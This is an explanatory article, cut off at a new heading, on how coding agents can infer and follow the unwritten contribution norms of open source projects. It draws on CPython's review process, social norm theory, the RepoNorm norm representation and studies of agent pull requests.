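# How coding agents can infer and obey the unwritten norms of software projects

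## How outside code enters an open source project

Open source software has a license that lets anyone read, copy and change its code. Anyone can change their own copy, but only the project's maintainers have the authority to accept or reject changes to the official version that other people download. Everyone else can only propose changes. Maintainers expect a proposal to work and to fit the project, for instance by following the conventions of the surrounding code and staying small enough to review. They write down some of these expectations and leave contributors to pick up the rest. Coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files, run commands and prepare contributions with little step-by-step human direction, now start a large share of all proposals. They face the same expectations as human contributors, often with less information about the project.

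### One bug fix, from report to merge

Many projects run on GitHub, a website that stores code and the discussion around it. GitHub is built on Git, a program that records each set of changes as a commit, with a message describing it. *Lifecycle of a pull request*, in the Python Developer's Guide, sets out the procedure used by the developers of CPython, the standard implementation of the Python language. One of its sample bugs is small enough to follow from start to finish. In that bug, a Python component that starts a new log file at set times permanently stopped doing so after one failed attempt.

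Anyone who notices a possible bug can open an issue in the project's issue tracker, a public list of bugs and requests, after checking that no one has already reported it. In the comments, contributors and maintainers work out whether the behavior is a bug and what should happen instead. Maintainers are expected to wait for that discussion to finish before merging a fix. *Accepting pull requests*, in the Python Developer's Guide, lists questions for a maintainer about to merge, and the first is whether people are still discussing the issue.

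The contributor then makes a fork, a personal copy of the repository (the project's files with their history), and inside it a branch, a separate line of work. At this stage the contributor makes every decision alone, with some help from tools. A command called patchcheck checks for steps people forget, such as updating the documentation. CPython's developers want contributors to run the entire test suite, because a change to logging may break some part of Python that looks unrelated. When the contributor commits, another tool checks the formatting and blocks the commit for problems as small as a missing line break at the end of a file.

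Most fixes also need an entry in the changelog, the list of changes that users read when they upgrade. The guide gives two versions of this entry for the logging bug. The preferred one is a single sentence naming the component and what Python no longer does wrong. The other adds a sentence describing the bug's symptoms. The guide acknowledges that the longer version is correct but advises against it because curious readers can follow the link to the issue.

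Next the contributor uploads the branch and opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted to the project for review. It shows the old and new code line by line, under a title and a description. A bot asks the contributor to sign a license agreement if they have never signed one. Some pull requests are very unlikely to be accepted. For example, CPython's maintainers usually reject those that only reformat code, and they close those that only update the year in a copyright notice.

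Next, servers build the software with the change included and run automated tests, a practice called continuous integration. CPython's settings generally prevent a merge while any check is failing. Even if the tests find no problems, the project may not want the change. A failure may come from an earlier merge or a test that fails at random, rather than from the change itself, so somebody has to read the output.

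People then review the code, looking for problems the tests miss, such as a fix that overlooks similar cases or breaks a program that relied on the old behavior. On GitHub, anyone who can read a repository can review its pull requests. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment, approve, or request changes. Reviewers can also comment on particular lines. GitHub's *Giving reviews* explains that replies to such a comment form a review thread, which stays visible in the pull request's timeline. A project can name "code owners" for parts of its code, and GitHub then asks them for a review whenever a pull request changes their files. Administrators can also require approvals before a merge.

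Review is the slow part of getting outside code accepted. CPython has far more people submitting pull requests than people able to review them, and nobody is employed as a reviewer. Its developers advise contributors who have heard nothing to wait a month before sending a reminder.

The contributor responds to a review by adding commits to the same branch, which updates the pull request. CPython's reviewers want earlier commits left unchanged so they can see what is new since their last review. This cycle repeats until the reviewers are satisfied. Reviewers send back maintainers' work in the same way.

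In CPython, only maintainers, called the core team, can merge a pull request. Most of the questions they review before merging are concrete, such as whether the pull request targets the right branch, whether the checks pass, whether the change breaks existing programs without a strong reason, and whether the changelog has an entry. Another question is whether the changes are acceptable, but the text beneath it only explains how to share unfinished work, so maintainers have to rely on their own standard. If the changes are acceptable, the maintainer squashes the commits into one and merges it, and may later copy the fix into older versions of Python.

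A pull request can also be closed without being merged, which is not always a judgment on the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes a study in which Ehsani and colleagues read rejected pull requests from agents and sorted them by cause. Most failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests broke. Anyone who wants to learn a project's standards from its rejections therefore has to exclude many of them.

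### Where projects put their expectations in writing

The contribution guide, usually called CONTRIBUTING, tells contributors what a project requires and is the oldest of the files that directly concern them. GitHub has linked to it from the pages for opening issues and pull requests since September 2012 (GitHub, *Contributing Guidelines*, 2012). The file can be in any of three places in a repository, and if there are several, GitHub links to only one (GitHub, *Setting guidelines for repository contributors*). A pull request template is a form for describing a pull request. GitHub automatically puts the template's text in the description box, and the contributor fills it in (GitHub, *Creating a pull request template for your repository*).

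Contribution guides are less common and less detailed than their prominence suggests. In *The Introduction of README and CONTRIBUTING Files in Open Source Software Development*, Gaughan, Champion and colleagues (2025) looked for both files in the top folders of projects that supply software to the Debian operating system. Of the 4,247 projects with at least one of the files, 714 (about one in six) had a contribution guide, not counting guides kept in other folders. Most first versions of the guides had fewer than 250 words and dealt with procedure. Projects also tended to publish them after a rush of contributions, so the guides often record what maintainers were already tired of explaining.

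More recently, projects have begun writing instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which typically contain commands to run and conventions to follow. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 67 prominent projects and communities with explicit rules on AI contributions, and found the rules in contribution guides, security policies, templates, instruction files and public announcements. An agent that reads only the instruction file can miss a ban in the contribution guide.

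Some of this material never reaches the repository. *Agentic Much?* (2026) surveyed 128,018 GitHub projects for files that coding agents leave or use. It found that 5,020 projects had told Git to keep such files out of the shared history, and 2,606 of those showed no other agent file. Any guidance in the excluded files stays on the developers' own machines, where an outsider's agent cannot read it.

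### What a coding agent does in a session

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, gives the model tools, loads files into its context and runs its commands. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) lists the usual tools as those for reading and writing files, building and testing, searching code, and operating version control.

In a typical session on the logging bug, the harness first combines its standing instructions, the user's request and any instruction file it finds into an opening text. The model replies with a request for an action, perhaps a search for the name of the faulty component. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to request the next action. This cycle continues as the model opens a file, edits it, runs a test, reads the error and edits again. When the model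 judges the work finished, it commits the change and, if its user has allowed this, opens a pull request. All its information about the project during the session comes from its training, what the harness loaded at the start and what the model chose to look up.

Coding agents differ in what they load at the start of a session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every session begins with an empty context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code then automatically loads the CLAUDE.md files and notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions about its user's corrections and preferences. It can also read a repository's AGENTS.md files in place of CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* compares CLAUDE.md to the briefing a capable new teammate would get on the first morning. The model reads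 these instructions as context and may not follow them, so a user who wants to be certain of preventing an action needs a hook, which in Claude Code is code that can block the action whatever the model decides.

The contribution guide is not on that list. Unless the user or an instruction file brings it in, the agent has to decide to open it, along with the pull request template, the neighboring code and the commit history. Past review threads are stored on GitHub's servers and are not included when someone copies a repository with Git, so the agent needs network access and a reason to look for them. GitHub's reminders do not help much either, because they appear on web pages. An agent that opens a pull request through GitHub's programming interface supplies the description itself and never sees the page with the link and the template.

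Agents also differ in how they get work and under whose name they submit it. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a maintainer can assign an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes the fix and opens the pull request, while Cognition's Devin takes requests through a chat or web interface. Both use their own bot accounts. In the pull requests studied in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex used the account of the developer who launched them, so a maintainer might see a familiar person's name on work that a model drafted. Researchers recognize such pull requests by the traces agents leave, and they count work without such traces as human. One method, in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), looks for telltale branch names, labels and commit authors.

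### How many pull requests agents open

The standard research collection, AIDev, holds 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened in 116,211 repositories up to August 1, 2025. That is now small compared with GitHub's newest platform-wide count, released on October 28 in its annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). Agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026 alone, roughly six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over those months, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub counts a pull request if a detectable agent wrote the first draft, and it treats the total as a minimum, according to Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026).

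These totals are too high for open source alone, because GitHub's activity figures generally include private repositories. The tracker behind Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) covers only public code. In its early November data, 21% of the 1,805 most recent public pull requests carried a visible agent mark, compared with 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 published with data as of December 1 (Amplifying, 2026). Its daily figures for May to October average about 142,000 public pull requests per weekday from six leading agents (Amplifying, 2026). That is a little over four million a month, a small fraction of GitHub's 110 million. Most of the gap presumably comes from private repositories and from agent use that only GitHub can detect.

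Some public agent pull requests come from maintainers using agents on their own projects, and the counts do not separate these from outsiders' pull requests. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) analyzed 25,264 agent pull requests in popular repositories and found that usually one developer reviewed or modified the agent's work, with nobody else involved. Even after all these deductions, a maintainer of a public project can routinely expect agent-written proposals, and each takes about as much reviewing as if a person had written it.

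### Starting without the history

Code review has always taught contributors what a project expects, as well as catching mistakes. The Carpentries, an organization that teaches computing skills to researchers, tells maintainers in *Reviewing Pull Requests* that the way they review sets a contributor's expectations about the project's priorities and standards. For example, someone whose CPython changelog entry describes a bug's symptoms before the fix may get a comment about it, and will leave that detail out the next time. After some months, the person knows a good deal that they never read in any guide, including which kinds of change are not worth proposing.

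An agent often gets no such education. In the AIDev sample from popular repositories, which ends in July 2025, only 39.7% of agent pull requests drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. Some of the rest will have been maintainers' own work, which they could merge without discussion. The comments also increasingly come from other programs. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopted these agents.

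An agent may also lose what it learned from a review by the next task. Within one pull request, it can respond much as a person would. Li and colleagues show a case in which Copilot responded to a reviewer's comment by fixing the code in a further commit and replying. But a new session starts from the files that the harness loads. Some products also save notes, but these record one user's corrections, so another contributor's agent working on the same project starts without them.

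## What makes something an unwritten norm

Suppose an agent assigned to the CPython logging bug reads the last fifty merged bug fixes. It might find that every fix came with a test, most changed fewer than a hundred lines, all used four-space indentation, and none added a dependency (outside code that a project needs to run). Maintainers may insist on some of these patterns and have no opinion about others. To tell them apart, the agent needs a concept of a norm that goes beyond what usually happens.

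### Habits, conventions, preferences and norms

According to *The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006), a rule of behavior is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it there on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too. Some people comply because they find that expectation legitimate, but others do so only if they also think somebody might reward or punish them.

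The definition covers situations where self-interest and the common interest partly conflict. For example, one large pull request is often less work for the author, but several small ones are easier to review. Contributors who split their work because others do and reviewers expect it are following a norm. If reviewers began accepting huge pull requests without complaint, many of these contributors would stop splitting their work.

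A shared habit does not depend on expectations in this way. In Bicchieri's example, people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, and each would keep wearing one even if everyone else stopped. Similarly, many programmers run the relevant tests before uploading a change because it saves them time, and they would do so in any project.

Conventions do depend on what other people do, but following one rarely requires a sacrifice. Bicchieri builds on the philosopher David Lewis, who defined conventions as solutions to coordination problems. In these problems, at least two arrangements would work, such as driving on the left or on the right, and everyone does better by choosing the one that others have chosen. Indenting with four spaces instead of two is a convention of this kind. In Bicchieri's account, nobody needs to punish people who break a convention, because they harm themselves by doing so.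 For example, a stock trader who uses the wrong hand signals won't be understood.

That last point fits software less well. Indenting differently does little harm to the contributor and mostly inconveniences the people who later have to read the file, so maintainers send such changes back. Bicchieri's theory allows for this. A dress code can be an optional fashion in one group and a strictly enforced norm in another, depending on what the members expect. Similarly, a coding convention becomes a norm of the project when maintainers expect contributors to follow it and object if they don't.

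A personal preference, unlike a norm, is a standard that someone would keep regardless of what others did. One maintainer may avoid abbreviations in variable names everywhere without thinking that colleagues ought to do the same. Written rules differ from norms because a group has codified them and usually attached formal penalties, such as a failing automated check that blocks a merge. People who break a norm face informal penalties, which in a software project might be a curt comment or no reply at all.

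Outside contributors have little say in these norms. Bicchieri notes that one group sometimes imposes norms on another, whose members then comply mostly out of fear of punishment or hope of reward. Someone who wants a change merged is often in that position with the maintainers, and so is an agent. An agent can comply with the maintainers' expectations without sharing their preferences, or having any preferences at all, but it has to work out what those expectations are.

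Prohibitions are especially hard to infer, because an observer who sees only that nobody does something can't tell whether anyone forbids it. Bicchieri concludes that one has to find out what people believe and expect. The fifty fixes without a new dependency may reflect a firm policy, or those bugs may just not have needed a new dependency. Reading more merged fixes would not settle the question, but one rejected pull request with an explanation might.

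### Rules on paper and rules in use

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, and found that their official regulations were often a poor guide to what they did. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) therefore concentrates on "working rules", the rules people actually use, monitor and enforce when they decide what to do. Working rules may match the formal law, fill gaps in it or contradict it. Ostrom calls something a rule only if most of the people it affects know about it and expect others to watch for violations and punish them.

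Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, adds that rules need not be written, and that the working rules can be identified as those participants would cite if asked to justify their actions to fellow participants. Code reviewers justify their decisions to other participants all the time. When they explain why a change can't go in, they may well appeal to something that isn't in the project's documents.

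Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, describes three possible relations between formal rules and working rules, the ones people actually follow. In the first, the two are roughly the same. CPython's ban on merging while a check fails is close to this, because the project's settings enforce it. In the second, the formal rules describe what people do only once social norms have supplemented or amended them. One item on the CPython merge list is whether the changes are acceptable, and maintainers supply the standard themselves. In the third, the formal rules have no evident relation to what people do, as when a contribution guide sends every proposal to a mailing list that no one has used for years. Cole warns against concluding from such cases that written rules don't matter, since in many settings they are a large part of what people follow.

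Cole reports that Ostrom and Sue Crawford treated a rule as a norm plus a specified penalty. By that definition, an unstated expectation backed by a known refusal to merge could count as a rule. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) questions how clear the boundary is, arguing that outside routine behavior one can always assume some "or else". For a coding agent, it is more useful to divide expectations by where it can find them. Written rules are in the project's documents or configuration, while unwritten norms are expectations that the project's members share and enforce but have not stated as rules.

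### Scattered, unstated and tacit norms

Developers who complain about an unwritten norm may mean that it is stated somewhere nobody can find, that nobody has stated it, or that nobody could state it. An agent's chances of inferring and following the norm are quite different in each case.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a scattered norm from Jinja, a Python library that fills templates with data to produce text such as web pages. The researchers asked an agent running the model Qwen 3.5 Flash to add an option to one of Jinja's functions. The agent's code passed all 171 functional checks, and the agent also wrote tests and updated the function's documentation. But it did not add a changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide requires and the task description did not mention. This rule is written down, but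 it is effectively unwritten for an agent that never opens the guide.

Scattered norms are the easiest to recover from text because they are stated somewhere, though finding them takes longer as a project ages. Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, collected 109 documents from PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three widely used toolkits for building neural networks, and traced their history through more than 1,700 commits. Over time, the rules spread across more files for particular tasks or roles. Maintainers also state expectations outside project documents, such as in review threads or commit messages. These remarks aren't written rules, but an agent can still read them if it finds them.

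Unstated norms are those that members could state if asked but have not, perhaps because they never had a reason to. Qiu and colleagues note that maintainers often introduce or revise rules only after a problem arises. Bicchieri's account suggests that this is because people can follow a norm without thinking about it and become aware of the expectations behind it only when someone fails to meet them.

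He et al. found an example in Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units that language models process. Some input contains surrogates, which are codes that represent a character only in pairs, and the library's fast part, written in Rust, can't accept them. The existing encoding function catches the resulting error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment in the code explains why. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks. Its code passed all 18 functional checks, but it called the Rust part directly and left out the repair. The comment was about the existing function, and the task description asked only that this function keep its repair. A careful reader could have inferred from the code and the comment that new encoding code needs the repair too. Such an inference remains a hypothesis until a maintainer confirms it, and the evidence is seldom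 as good as a comment that gives the reason.

Tacit norms are the hardest, because asking the maintainers may not help. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*. His example was a cyclist who keeps balance without being able to explain how. Similarly, medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to learn at the bedside to recognize it in a patient. Polanyi's explanation is that people rely on many small details while attending to the whole, and lose sight of the whole if they focus on the details. An experienced maintainer who sees at a glance that a patch doesn't belong in the project may recognize this the way a doctor recognizes a disease.

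Polanyi thought tacit knowledge was partly within reach. Studies of movement can identify some components of a skill, though never all of them, and teachers pass skills on through examples from which the pupil has to work out the rest. A model might similarly learn from a long record of accepted and rejected patches to predict whether a maintainer will accept a new one, without producing any rule that a person could check.

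Polanyi also describes experiments in which people learned to anticipate an electric shock when they saw certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when questioned. If reviewers are sometimes wrong in the same way about why they dislike a change, an agent that accepts every explanation they give will learn some false norms. This extrapolates from Polanyi's examples, which concern individuals' skills and perceptions rather than a group's shared expectations.

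Following a written norm still requires judgment. Under Jinja's guide, contributors should update the relevant documentation, but they have to decide which pages are relevant.

### A norm in four parts

An agent that has inferred a norm needs to record it precisely enough for someone to check. The RepoNorm system, built by He and colleagues, extracts norms from a project's documents, code and history and represents each one as n = (r, s, c, e). The rule r is the behavior the norm calls for. The scope s lists the files the norm governs, as paths or path patterns. The condition c describes when the norm applies, and e records any exception.

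Their simplest example is the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", pytest being a popular tool for testing Python code. If the project keeps its tests in a folder called tests, the norm looks like this:

- Rule: use pytest.
- Scope: tests/**, meaning everything in the tests folder.
- Condition: when adding new tests.
- Exception: none.

Without the condition, the norm would wrongly require every test in the folder to use pytest. The quoted sentence covers only new tests, and the project may have hundreds of older ones written for a different tool. An agent that believed the shortened version might convert them all while fixing an unrelated bug, leaving a reviewer with thousands of changed lines to read. Checking the source would not expose the mistake, because the quotation is genuine, so He and colleagues separately check whether the evidence supports the scope and the condition.

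They also distinguish a norm's scope from the place where the evidence for it was found. In Tiktoken, the evidence is in an existing function, but the norm applies to any new code that passes text to the Rust part.

He and colleagues also give each norm one of three strengths. A norm is "required" if it is an applicable requirement or a setting that the project enforces, "recommended" if it is explicitly recommended, and "observed" if it is a convention that the source code supports. Jinja's changelog rule is required. Several Jinja functions that pick one item from a list return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty, and they class this norm as observed because the evidence for it is the code's behavior.

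These labels mostly reflect the type of evidence, not how much maintainers care. If maintainers enforce an expectation in every review but have never written it down, the code can at most show it as observed, while a forgotten sentence in the contribution guide could still count as required. By Bicchieri's standard, an observed norm is only a candidate. The code can show that a pattern exists and where it stops, but someone still has to establish that people in the project would mind if a contributor departed from it.

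### Four hard cases

If one person wrote all two hundred files in a project, and they all handle errors the same way, that is evidence of only one person's habit. He et al. apply similar reasoning to code. Jinja's functions for finding the smallest and largest item share a helper function, so their matching behavior doesn't count as support from two separate implementations. The error-handling pattern could still be a norm for outsiders if its author is also the maintainer and would reject anything else. A second contributor's pull request would be better evidence, particularly if the maintainer asked for the usual error handling in it. Until there is one, an agent can reasonably copy the pattern in new code, where doing so has almost no downside, but it has no grounds for correcting other people's code to match.

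A rule in the contribution guide that nobody enforces would not be a working rule for Ostrom. Cole agrees that with little enough enforcement a rule becomes something weaker, such as a guideline or an empty gesture, but thinks that any cutoff is subjective. A project's history may not show how much enforcement there is, either. If all contributors comply, reviewers have nothing to object to, so a lack of objections doesn't show that a rule is unenforced. Pull requests that break the rule and get merged anyway are better evidence, but even these can mislead an outsider's agent if maintainers excuse each other and hold strangers to the text. Similarly, police tolerate some speeding, as Ostrom mentions, but a driver from elsewhere would be unwise to guess how much. A neglected rule is still a written rule, and its neglect can at most show that the members share no expectation behind it.

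A third project has a reviewer who asks in every review for import statements in alphabetical order, while colleagues merge code with the imports in any order. This is a personal preference, because too few members follow the rule or expect others to. An agent that counted comments could easily mistake this preference for a norm, since one busy reviewer can write most of the comments in a project. But if the reviewer is the code owner for one folder and has to approve every change to it, contributors to that folder have good reason to expect enforcement. The agent should then record a norm that applies only to that folder.

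Many projects label some easy tasks as "good first issues". Qiu and colleagues list these labels among the ways projects help newcomers find suitable work. Experienced contributors may leave such issues alone even though they could fix them in minutes, because the project would lose a chance to train somebody. If they do so because they expect it of each other, this is a norm in Bicchieri's full sense, with a conflict between individual credit and the common good. A dispute at the plotting library matplotlib centered on whether an agent may take such an issue.

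An agent can see very little of this norm. The norm is a prohibition, so the code contains no examples of it. It applies to issues, which have no file path, so its scope would have to include labels as well as files. It also depends on who is contributing, and before agents were common, maintainers had little reason to specify that the beginner should be human. An agent can read the label, but could take it as an invitation because it marks the task as easy and suitable for a first contribution.

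## Evidence that projects rely on norms they have not written down

Researchers look for traces of a project's unwritten norms in its activity logs and code reviews. The logs may show people routinely doing things that the contribution guide doesn't mention. Reviewers may ask for changes that have nothing to do with whether the code works, or reject code that works.

### What contribution guides leave out

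Elazhary, Storey and colleagues (2019), in *Do as I Do, Not as I Say*, compared the contribution guides of GitHub projects with what people in those projects did. They took the 100 projects with the most contributors among those using continuous integration, dropped 28 whose guides were very short or only linked elsewhere, and sorted every statement in the remaining 72 guides by topic. GitHub's event log, which records actions such as opening an issue or pushing a commit, was available for 53 of these projects. They collected four weeks of it and used process-mining software to reconstruct the paths contributions took.

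About 68% of the 53 projects told contributors to work through pull requests. In all but one project, people also committed changes straight to the main branch without a linked pull request. On average, 93% of commits were made this way. The study's main result, that about 68% of the projects diverge significantly from their expected process, seems to rest on this comparison.

That gap is weaker evidence of unwritten norms than it looks. Only people with write access can commit directly, and the researchers acknowledge that a guide may not apply to the core team. They also matched commits to pull requests using references that developers typed, so some of the commits they counted as direct may have gone through review.

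Their finding about reopening is stronger evidence of unwritten norms. During the four weeks, people reopened pull requests in 68% of the projects and issues in 51%, but the guides did not explain when or why a contributor should do this. A contributor whose pull request was closed must therefore work out from precedent whether asking to reopen it would be welcome. Conversely, fourteen guides asked contributors to link related issues, commits and pull requests to each other, but people rarely did.

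Direct commits can even follow a deliberate policy that outsiders never see. *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the mailing lists of 208 projects in the Apache Incubator, which prepares projects to join the Apache Software Foundation. The Incubator's policies do not cover how code gets into a project. Projects usually choose between "review then commit" and "commit then review", and in a 2017 email one developer of the programming tool NetBeans told the others that most Apache projects used "commit then review" for everything. Across the 208 projects, the topics with the most formal policies were not the ones that took up most of the day-to-day governance. When people discussed heavily regulated topics, though, their language tended to follow the policies.

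Some contribution guides omit whole subjects. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (Zheng, Zhou and Tan, 2026) cites a study by Fronchetti and colleagues in which 52% of projects had no guidance on at least three of six subjects that newcomers need. Projects commonly omitted how to choose a task and how to talk to the community.

Qiu and colleagues studied PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle and found that all three document coding style, testing requirements and the contribution workflow, including how to set up a development environment, submit a change, get it reviewed and propose a feature. The projects differ much more in what they write about roles, how contributors earn them, and how the project rewards people. They also tended to document rules about roles later than rules about the workflow.

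Qiu and colleagues read only documents, up to the end of 2024, so they cannot list the rules that exist only in practice. Their closest evidence is a few documents whose wording shows that the practice came first. PyTorch's governance document, added in 2019, named people who already seemed to be serving as maintainers, core developers and moderators. The project's design philosophy set out principles that had "developed over time". TensorFlow's guide to reviewing changes to its programming interface collected topics that kept coming up in a twice-weekly review. TensorFlow had documented how to submit such changes before it documented how reviewers would judge them. In these cases, the rules that were at first unwritten concerned who makes decisions and what reviewers look for.

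### Norms that contributors learn in review

If reviewers enforce expectations about style, patches should come to resemble the project's earlier code as review proceeds. Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio (2021), in *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?*, tested this on 27,736 reviewed patches from OpenStack, a collection of software for running cloud computing services. They used n-gram models, which estimate how likely each token (a word or symbol of code) is, given the few tokens before it. For a patch of N tokens, the standard measure of how poorly such a model predicts the patch is its cross-entropy:

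H = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | the previous n − 1 tokens)

One study used n-gram language models, with n from 3 to 9, to measure the cross-entropy of patches, which is lower for more familiar code. Patches tended to have lower cross-entropy after review than when first submitted, most clearly in Python files, and accepted patches had lower cross-entropy than abandoned ones.

This is consistent with reviewers enforcing local habits, but a patch may also become more predictable because a written style guide required the change or because the author reused more existing code. The researchers call their study preliminary and chart both differences without reporting a significance test for either.

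Reviewers' comments make the first explanation more plausible. *Demystifying Code Snippets in Code Reviews* (2023) examined cases in OpenStack and Qt, a toolkit for building applications, where reviewers wrote out the code they wanted to see. One of their main purposes was to get the author to follow the code style, and 62.1% of developers accepted the suggestion. The study also cites a 2014 finding that a third of reviews included feedback on conventions, which developers often hadn't known about.

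In a larger study, *Implicit Mentoring*, Feng, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) measured how often reviewers explain themselves, looking for comments that combine an explanation with a suggestion, an instruction or help in fixing an error. They labeled 384 comments by hand and trained a classifier, which had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.90. They then applied it to 511,314 comments on 107,895 pull requests in 37 Apache projects, excluding comments by the pull requests' authors. They found at least one such comment in 27.41% of the pull requests.

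The share of pull requests in which someone teaches a norm could be higher or lower than 27.41%, because the study counted mentoring, which only partly overlaps with teaching norms. One of its examples of mentoring tells the author to run a certain tool before opening a pull request, which does pass on an expectation. Another suggests restarting an overloaded test system, which doesn't. Its examples of comments that are not mentoring include one objecting that a new file lacks the Apache header and that there is no test. That reviewer is enforcing the project's expectations without explaining them.

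Long-standing members apparently still have things to learn about their own projects, sometimes from newer ones. Mentors had at least six months' more experience than the people they advised in only about half of the cases, and at least six months' less in 16%, counting experience from each person's first contribution to the project.

People also learn by watching. In *Towards the First Code Contribution* (2024), one participant recommended observing a project's coding practice for a long time before joining in. An agent could similarly read old review threads, although it would find many demands that, like the one about the Apache header, come without a reason.

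### Why "13% for technical reasons" is misleading

A much-repeated statistic, which seems to show that projects rarely turn down contributions because of the code itself, has a different denominator and meaning in its source than in a later paper that cites it. The later paper, *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* (Calefato, Lanubile and Novielli, 2017), states that only about 13% of reviewed pull requests "were closed without merging for purely technical reasons". It attributes this figure to *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* (Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2014).

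Gousios and colleagues collected 166,884 pull requests from 291 projects and used automatic checks to decide which had been merged. About 85% had been. They then read a random sample of 350 of the rest to find out why they hadn't been merged. The 13% is a share of those 350 and would be about 2% of all the pull requests.

| Reason for closing | Share of the 350 |
|---|---|
| Overtaken by other work (superseded, conflicting or obsolete) | 27% |
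| Unneeded, duplicate or deferred | 16% |
| Implementation incorrect, missing or not following project standards | 13% |
| Did not follow the project's conventions for pull requests | 9% |
| Tests failed | 1% |
| Merged after all | 19% |
| Unknown | 15% |

The sample wrongly included some merges that the automatic checks had missed, which made up 19% of it. Excluding those and the unknown cases raises the 13% to about 20%. The category also includes code that works but departs from project standards, so it is not purely technical.

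The 9% who broke conventions for pull requests are the clearest evidence of norms in the table. Some of the 13%, and perhaps some of the people who proposed things the project didn't want, are also evidence of norms. Gousios and colleagues did not record whether anyone had written those expectations down, but they suggest that the process may be less transparent to potential contributors than to a project's core team.

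Studies of agents' pull requests have the same difficulty with categories. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). They attributed 35.7% to a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests, and 31.2% to workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Ehsani and colleagues' *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributed 22% of 600 rejections to problems with the code, while *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributed 4.4% of 92 rejections to technical reasons. Part of this spread must come from how each study drew its categories, so none of these figures can be used to estimate how often agents break norms.

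Merged pull requests may be more informative than rejected ones. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests, 56 of which were merged only after the agent revised its work in response to a reviewer or the reviewer added commits. These changes, which a count of rejections would miss, commonly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the repository's own conventions, and less often with what the code was supposed to do.

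### Effort as a sign of commitment

Most of these studies sampled large or popular projects, which may not be where unwritten norms matter most. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026), a workshop report, records participants' impression that rules tend to replace norms when a community grows from about 50 members to 100. If they are right, smaller projects leave more unwritten than the ones researchers have studied, and they also have less history from which an agent could learn.

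Most of the studies of human contributors also describe a time when writing a contribution took effort, so they could not show which norms depended on that effort. Maintainers' accounts from late 2026 suggest that at least one norm did.

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a query engine written in Rust. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) starts from an exchange that contributors and maintainers used to take for granted. To open a pull request, someone had to learn Rust, DataFusion and the project's process. Lamb treated that effort as evidence of commitment and felt that the maintainers owed the person a review in return. It was good evidence because few people would go to so much trouble for a project they did not care about. With a coding agent, a short prompt can produce a pull request that looks as if it took just as much work.

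DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled between June and October. One account opened twelve in under three hours. Lamb infers from volume and style that most new pull requests came from short prompts, probably with little or no human review. The counts do not separate agents' work from people's.

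The maintainers responded by writing some of their expectations down and enforcing others more strictly:

- Contributors without write access may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts, so they have to choose the ones that matter most to them.
- The project's AI policy now asks agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight.
- A script identifies prolific authors, and maintainers close their pull requests much sooner if review comments go unanswered or the replies are clearly unedited agent output.
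- Automated tests run on the contributor's own GitHub allowance. Before this change, jobs sometimes waited more than seven hours to start.

Lamb also requests changes far more often, even on pull requests that someone else has approved. In one case, this reduced a pull request from more than 1,200 lines to 191.

Newcomers have lost the most. Gousios and colleagues found that in 2012 and 2013, projects merged outsiders' pull requests about as quickly as core members'. Lamb used to put new contributors first, but *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) gives priority to people who use the software, past contributors, pull requests that others have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Lamb concedes that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for people without a track record. This is one maintainer's plan on a personal blog, not a project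 rule, but it may determine how long a newcomer's pull request waits.

### The person behind the pull request

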